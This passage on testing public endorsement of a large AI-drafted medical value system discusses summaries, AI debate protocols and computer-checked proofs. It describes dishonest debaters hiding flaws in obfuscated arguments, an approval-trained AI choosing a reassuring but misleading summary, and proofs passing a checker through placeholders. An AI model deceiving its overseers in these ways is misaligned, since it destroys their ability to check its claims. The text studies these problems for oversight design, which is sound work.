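Each panellist is consistent, since each rejects one of the principles that lead to the verdict. Yet each principle wins a majority, while all three panellists reject the verdict they jointly require. This is an example of the *discursive dilemma*. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent result if it accepts any consistent combination of opinions, counts everyone equally, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

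The service could count only the votes on principles and accept whatever verdict follows from them, but it would take the ventilator away against the wishes of all three panel members. If it counted only the votes on verdicts, it would keep the ventilator in place but would have to drop a principle that most of the panel supports, and the votes don't show which one to drop.

Larger majorities help when there are few principles. If more than two-thirds of a panel accepts each of three principles, the rejections add up to less than 100 percent of the panel, so at least one person accepts all three. With 4,000 principles, the same guarantee requires more than 99.975 percent support for each, which in a panel of 400 means unanimity.

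The testers should therefore ask panellists about combined verdicts as well as single principles, and return any conflict to the panel. They shouldn't let the proposer resolve it without the panel's knowledge, because choosing which majority to overrule is a moral decision.

A panellist who knows her own 40 principles still has to trust the other panels about the remaining 3,960. This is also deference, but it can be well founded if she knows how those panels did on their comprehension tests. To find out whether panellists' acceptance depends on the test results, the testers can show the results to a random half of them before the final vote and to the rest afterwards. Suppose a panel that examined important principles failed its test. If the panellists who knew this accept the system as readily as those who didn't, their trust probably doesn't depend on the other panels' understanding.

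### Endorsing a short summary

Suppose the service condenses the system into ten principles on a single page. Testing panellists on this page shows whether they can apply those ten principles. How much the results show about the full system depends on how often the page and the system lead to the same verdict, which testers have to measure separately.

They can draw a large random sample of cases, have independent readers derive verdicts from the page alone, and compare these with the full system's verdicts. Suppose the two differ in 6 percent of cases, and a panellist who understands the page would reject at most 1 percent of its verdicts. If she would reject one of the full system's verdicts, either the page gives the same verdict, which can be true of at most 1 percent of cases, or it gives a different one, which can be true of at most 6 percent. She would therefore reject at most 7 percent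 of the full system's verdicts, and most of her uncertainty about the system comes from the differences between it and the page that summarizes it.

The 6 percent is also unlikely to be a random sample of cases. Summaries leave out exceptions and rare combinations of principles, where the objectionable verdicts often are. If the ventilator case arises in 1 decision in 10,000, leaving it out lowers agreement by only 0.01 percentage points.

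A summary written by the proposer can mislead people without containing anything false. Hundreds of possible one-page summaries may agree with the system 94 percent of the time, and an AI trained on human approval will tend to choose the one readers like best. "Treatment goes where it does the most good, and doctors review every decision daily" is accurate and reassuring, but a patient on a ventilator might mistake it for a promise of careful attention.

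Independent readers should write the page instead, and opponents of the system should add the differences between the page and the full system that they consider most serious. The service can also give the page legal priority, so that it prevails wherever the two differ unless a panel has approved the exception. The panellists would then have endorsed a text that governs the decisions, though someone would still have to find the differences and bring them to a panel.

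### Letting opposed AIs find the step to check

A panellist doesn't need to check all 50 steps of a derivation if a critic can show her the wrong one. The health service could have one AI defend the system's verdicts and another look for errors, as in the debates described earlier. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little of such a debate a judge has to read. Its measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no entries) the judge must inspect to be sure of the right answer.

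Their main method is *cross-examination*. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. If each step combines two inputs, the judge reads which step Bob has chosen, then Alice's result for that step and the two inputs. For a computation of *m* steps, this takes at most

log₂(*m*) + 3 bits.

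A computation of about a million steps requires 20 + 3 = 23 bits. A billion steps require only 33, because each doubling of the length adds one bit to the step's address. The judge can't do much better, since any question whose answer depends on all *n* bits of input requires at least log₂(*n*) bits.

This could work well for checking what the system implies. If the defending AI writes out why a patient comes third on a list, the critic can redo the derivation and point to step 37, where the AI treated the patient as non-urgent. The panellist then only has to check the definition of "urgent".

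#### When nobody can find the flaw

Many claims about the system don't come with a derivation that a critic can redo. The general theorem about query complexity assumes all-powerful debaters, who can always find an error if there is one. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in trials with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

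Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller primes, although nobody has published the factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no such factors picks a number *X* and claims that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number.

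Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried by the physics questions in their trials, where they could construct dishonest arguments that looked like honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue from that claim to their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and they do this ten times with independent claims, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000. But each claim sounds reasonable, and the honest debater may not know which are false.

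For the health service, the claim might be that no pair of principles ever causes a ventilator to be taken from a conscious patient. The defending AI divides the 7,998,000 pairs into 7,998 batches of 1,000 and says every batch is safe. The critic has seen many similar systems and strongly suspects a fault, but it can't find one because the pairs can interact in so many circumstances. If only one batch contains a fault, a panellist who checks 100 at random has about a 1 percent chance of picking it. The debate would look almost the same if the system were safe and the critic were objecting in bad faith.

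Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably expose a mistake. The argument must be either small enough for the search to find a single flaw or robust enough that only many flaws together could make its conclusion wrong.

#### Making the critic estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the critic's task so that it no longer has to find the flaw. Their protocol has these steps:

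1. The *prover* divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way, until it reaches a question simple enough for a person to judge.

If neither debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the ventilator example, the estimator could give each of the 7,998 batches a 99.99 percent probability of being safe. If faults in different batches are independent, the probability that all are safe is 0.9999⁷⁹⁹⁸, or 45 percent, so the estimator has cast doubt on the whole claim. To win, the prover has to show that 99.99 percent is unreasonable for a particular batch, so being vague about where the fault might be doesn't help it.

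The prover would face the same difficulty if every batch really were safe. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors guarantee that an honest prover can win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the conclusion. "Every one of 7,998 batches is safe" is very unstable. The protocol rejects such arguments whether they are true or false. This is cautious, but it prevents the protocol from certifying the assurance that patients might want most. It could more easily handle a claim that most batches are safe.

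(The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the mistake, so even a proof about how to check arguments needed checking.)

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, handle the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Suppose an AI says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, and everyone has agreed to accept the claim if a majority do. If it is false, at most half the papers can support it, so the AI must be wrong about at least one-sixth of them. A critic who picks one of the allegedly supporting papers at random will find a false one with probability

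(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If the AI says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake could reverse the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50. The protocol lets the critic win by showing that the argument is this sensitive to a single mistake.

This can save a lot of checking. Suppose each claim rests on 99 others, for three levels, and the critic has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false one at each level. One run then has a 1/64 chance of finding a false claim at the bottom, and about 190 runs have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking every claim at the bottom would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people only as a source of answers and assumes nothing about how they reach them.

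#### What these results assume about people

All these results either treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a source that gives one fixed answer to each question, or assume a known function that determines the answer. That is reasonable for questions about what the system implies, such as whether a patient is urgent, because the text determines the answer and independent readers can agree on an answer key.

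A panellist's answer to "Is it acceptable to take the ventilator away?" may change with the wording or from one week to the next, and there is no answer key to show whether the protocol succeeded. Even when there is an answer key, real judges are far from reliable. Those in Carro and colleagues' study were right only 57.6 percent of the time after a debate.

The protocols also require everyone to agree in advance on how to combine the smaller answers. For an empirical claim, following the majority of papers may be acceptable. For values, people may disagree about how to combine the answers. For example, they may agree that each of many delays for disabled patients is acceptable but disagree about whether the system as a whole is.

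So the service should use opposed AIs mainly to establish what the system does, and ask panellists to judge the result. A panellist's acceptance would then depend on implications she hasn't seen, but only through the critic, because she would reconsider if it found a fault. How useful this is depends on how well the critic finds faults, which the testers can measure by planting some and counting how many it catches.

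### Endorsing the procedure instead of the result

The service could also ask people to approve the procedure that produced the 4,000 principles. For example, an AI drafts the system, patients and staff criticise it, the AI revises it, and opponents then have three months to search for bad verdicts. This procedure fits on a page, so one person can survey it, and all the tests in the earlier sections apply. To check comprehension, the service could ask panellists what happens if patients and staff still disagree after the revision.

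The most useful test varies whether the drafters followed the procedure and whether the panellist likes the outcome. Here are invented results for one disputed rule, with panellists assigned at random to read one of two hypothetical accounts of how it came about:

| | Drafters followed the procedure | Drafters skipped the patients' criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Panellists who like the rule | 84% accept it | 81% accept it |
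| Panellists who dislike the rule | 66% accept it | 31% accept it |

People who like the rule hardly care how the drafters arrived at it, so the testers learn little about the procedure from their acceptance. Those who dislike it are 35 points more willing to accept it if the drafters listened to patients first. The testers should therefore focus mainly on people who lose under a decision.

#### Whether people accept such procedures

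*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) reports surveys of Americans about procedures for settling moral disagreements. The first survey had about 1,000 online respondents, who were not nationally representative, and covered seven ways to choose a social policy: democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, agreement among friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts.

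On average, respondents supported all seven procedures. Support rose when the question described a future society of intelligent and well-meaning people, and fell when respondents had to imagine that the procedure had reached the opposite of their own view. It fell further when the disputed issue was abortion, but even then Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found net support for every procedure except friends and family.

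Some of this support may be wishful. Respondents expected every procedure to move towards their own opinions, and those who expected this more strongly tended to be more supportive. The correlations were below 0.5, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also warn that people tend to agree with survey statements in general, which would inflate support for all seven procedures.

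In a follow-up survey, support was similar when the researchers reworded the question. Support fell when they described the decision-makers as having different moral or political views from the respondent, or reminded respondents that decision-makers have flaws. It was much lower when benevolent AIs made the decisions instead of benevolent future humans.

Hobbhahn and Landgrebe attribute this last difference to greater trust in humans because, they say, nothing else had changed. But the human version described a society in which everyone was highly intelligent and had all their physical needs met, while the AI version described only the decision-makers. The two versions also came from separate surveys. Distrust of AI could still plausibly explain much of the large drop, but a test like the hospital one would change only who decides and assign the versions at random.

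A third survey, *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, asked 1,000 Americans which instructions a powerful AI should follow. Letting the company that made it decide was the least popular option. The most popular across the scenarios was to consider many outcomes and do what the AI believes is best for society, which gives the AI wide discretion. This is hard to reconcile with the dislike of AI decision-makers in the follow-up. Perhaps respondents took the AI's existence for granted and chose the best-sounding way to use it. The word "best" may also have made the instruction more appealing, since few people would prefer a worse outcome.

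Its popularity also shows why a short description doesn't make a procedure surveyable. Anyone can read the instruction in a few seconds, but everything important depends on the AI's judgement of what is best, which nobody has examined. The procedure with patients, staff and opponents takes longer to describe, but people outside the AI can observe most of its steps.

Respondents may also misunderstand simple descriptions. In trial runs of the third survey, the researchers asked people for examples of what the AI could and couldn't do. Answers in the first four runs showed that participants had misunderstood the description, and the researchers used the wording from the fifth. People who run a service that asks users to approve a procedure should expect to rewrite the page describing it several times too.

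Two other studies suggest what else to measure. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people who saw little benefit in AI were less willing to join discussions that used it, and expected those discussions to be of lower quality. People who saw large benefits and small risks treated AI-run discussions much like those run by humans. The service should therefore report acceptance separately for people with different attitudes to AI, since an average could hide differences between them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) found in an experiment that a visualisation increased participants' respect for the people behind a set of proposals, including those who supported decisions the participants opposed. This respect may make a lost vote easier to accept, but someone can respect the winners without understanding the procedure or agreeing to be bound by it.

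### Trusting a proof that nobody can read

Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about whether people can know a result when no one can survey its proof. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They assumed that some map needs five colours, considered the smallest such map, and showed that it would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions. They needed a computer to check that every one of these arrangements leads to a contradiction.

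As Secco and Pereira (2017) explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was a new kind of proof. A traditional proof convinces people, can be put in formal terms and is surveyable, but this one was not surveyable because nobody could check its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians had to rely on the computer, much as scientists rely on an instrument, so Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem from experience and not by pure reasoning.

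Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that an expert's proof doesn't become a different kind of proof because a student can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that calculation has always relied partly on experience, whether people or machines do it. Swart (1980) held that all mathematical truths are a priori, however people reach them, but introduced a category between conjecture and theorem. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that people know a computer-proved theorem only from experience, but added that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's.

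O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability is more useful for the health service. Local surveyability is the ability to check every step of a proof, and global surveyability is the ability to grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. A mathematician can understand why eliminating every arrangement would prove the four-colour theorem while trusting a computer to check the arrangements. Similarly, a good summary might give a panellist some global grasp of the 4,000 principles, while cross-examination lets her check single steps.

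Mathematicians have also found better grounds for trust. In 2005 they completed a version of the four-colour proof that could be verified by a *proof assistant*, a program that checks each logical step. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the checking part of the proof assistant Lean is kept small so that people can audit it and don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if it was an AI. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes other standards that developed after the early controversies, such as publishing code that others can rerun and separating the computed parts of an argument from the conceptual ones.

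These methods can support results too long for anyone to read. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites a 2016 proof of almost 200 terabytes that a program has verified and nobody has read. But a passed check can mislead people who don't ask what it assumed. In one audit that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes, 19 of 44 proofs that had passed through the proof checker Lean relied on a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a result without proof. Lean can expose these placeholders by listing every assumption a proof uses.

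#### Where the comparison fails

A health service could build a similar checker to confirm that each verdict follows from the principles. Listing the assumptions would help much less than it does in mathematics, where a proof usually derives a great deal from a few axioms that people can examine. In the national system, the 4,000 principles are themselves the assumptions, so the list would have to include all of them.

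The cases also play a different role in ethics than in mathematics. Once mathematicians trust the computer, they have no reason to object to any of the thousand arrangements. When a valid proof has a surprising consequence, they usually correct their intuition, but a surprising moral verdict may be a reason to correct the principle. A panellist who understands the overall structure but trusts a checker about the cases therefore hasn't examined the verdicts most likely to change her mind.

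Finally, values may need people's consent in a way that theorems don't. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that values are not fixed facts to be discovered, and that communities settle what they care about partly by deliberating. It compares this to an election, where even a perfect prediction of the winner couldn't replace the vote. A moral realist would reject the first claim, but could still accept that people who must live under the rules should help choose them.

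Even in mathematics, trust doesn't replace understanding. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will produce many certified proofs that add little to what people understand. Yu's *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) asks what would count as understanding a result whose proof nobody could read in a lifetime. People can understand parts of such a result and have good grounds to trust the rest. The same combination may justify a cautious trial of the 4,000 principles. But where someone endorses principles on trust, their endorsement adds no evidence about the values beyond the evidence for trusting the checker or the procedure.

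### Which tests still work at this scale

Some tests need about the same number of panellists however large the value system is, because that number depends on the size of the difference the testers want to detect. Other tests require more searching as the system grows. The table compares the five kinds of test that can follow a comprehension check.

| Test | What becomes harder | What it can still reveal | Dependence on AI |
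|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Confirming that two full versions are equivalent | Whether the wording of a summary affects acceptance | Low for a summary, high for the full text |
| Presenter and reasons | Checking whether a reason is true of the whole system | Whom people trust, and whether they weigh the main reasons | Low |
| Strong counterarguments | Finding the worst implications | Whether people still accept the system after seeing them | High |
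| Paired rivals | Finding the cases where two systems differ most | Which system people prefer in those cases | High, on both sides |
| Delay | Remembering more than the main principles | Whether acceptance and a grasp of the main principles last | Low, unless people need help to find new cases |

Testers can still run the wording test with 2,880 people and a one-page summary, but a pass gives no information about the thousands of principles that the page leaves out. Changing the presenter also becomes less informative. Panellists can't check most of the material themselves, so they have to trust somebody, and it may be sensible for them to trust an independent hospital more than the AI's developer. If their responses differ by presenter, that is weaker evidence of faulty reasoning than it was for the charter.

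Changing the reasons is still useful for the system's main ideas. But a false claim about how 4,000 principles interact would fool careful people too, so the testers must use only reasons that panellists can check against the summary.

Asking again after a delay also takes about as much work for a large system as for a small one, but on its own it mostly measures memory and a wish to be consistent. It is more informative if the service uses the system in a few hospitals during the delay, under doctors who can suspend its verdicts. Real patients will then present combinations that nobody thought to test, and panellists can judge those. Finding cases this way needs less AI help than a search does, but it puts the patients at risk.

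Strong counterarguments and paired rivals are still informative because a panellist can judge one bad implication, or one case on which two systems disagree, without surveying the whole system. But the testers need AIs to find these cases among millions, and if the AIs search poorly, people's continued acceptance of the system is weak evidence that they understand it. For example, two AI debaters from the proposer's developer may both leave out the best objection.

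The service should therefore spend most of its budget on independent critics and on measuring what they miss. If a critic finds most of the planted faults, panellists who still accept the system after seeing the worst faults the critic found have given meaningful evidence about faults of that kind. Otherwise, their acceptance is evidence about little beyond the cases they saw.
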